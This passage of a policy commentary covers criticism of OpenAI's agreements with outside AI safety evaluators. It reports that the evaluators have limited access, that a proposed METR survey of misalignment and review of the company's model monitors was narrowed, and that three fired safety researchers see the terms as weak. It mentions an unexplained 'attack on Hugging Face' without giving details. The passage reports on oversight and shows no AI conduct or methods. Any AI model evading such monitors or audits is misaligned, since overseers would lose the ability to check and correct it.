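thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. An employee might come across an undeclared model or an ignored warning by chance, whereas an evaluator with an agreed list of files would probably see only what somebody had thought to include.

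Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls the work with METR extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is smaller than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader second assessment of its monitors, but the two have not settled its scope.

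Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi expects the firings, justified or not, to discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators.

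OpenAI says the agreements carry out its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement it and five other companies signed in September. It argues that access must be balanced against security and confidentiality, that each engagement should have an agreed scope, and that the industry has no standard rules for this work yet. It developed its procedures with input from the evaluators.

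This explains why OpenAI chose limited access, but it doesn't answer the objection that Altman promised more. The agreements could satisfy the Accord and still fall short of his pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Calvin thinks the four projects are reasonable if they are a first step towards evaluations with broader scope and permissions. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.
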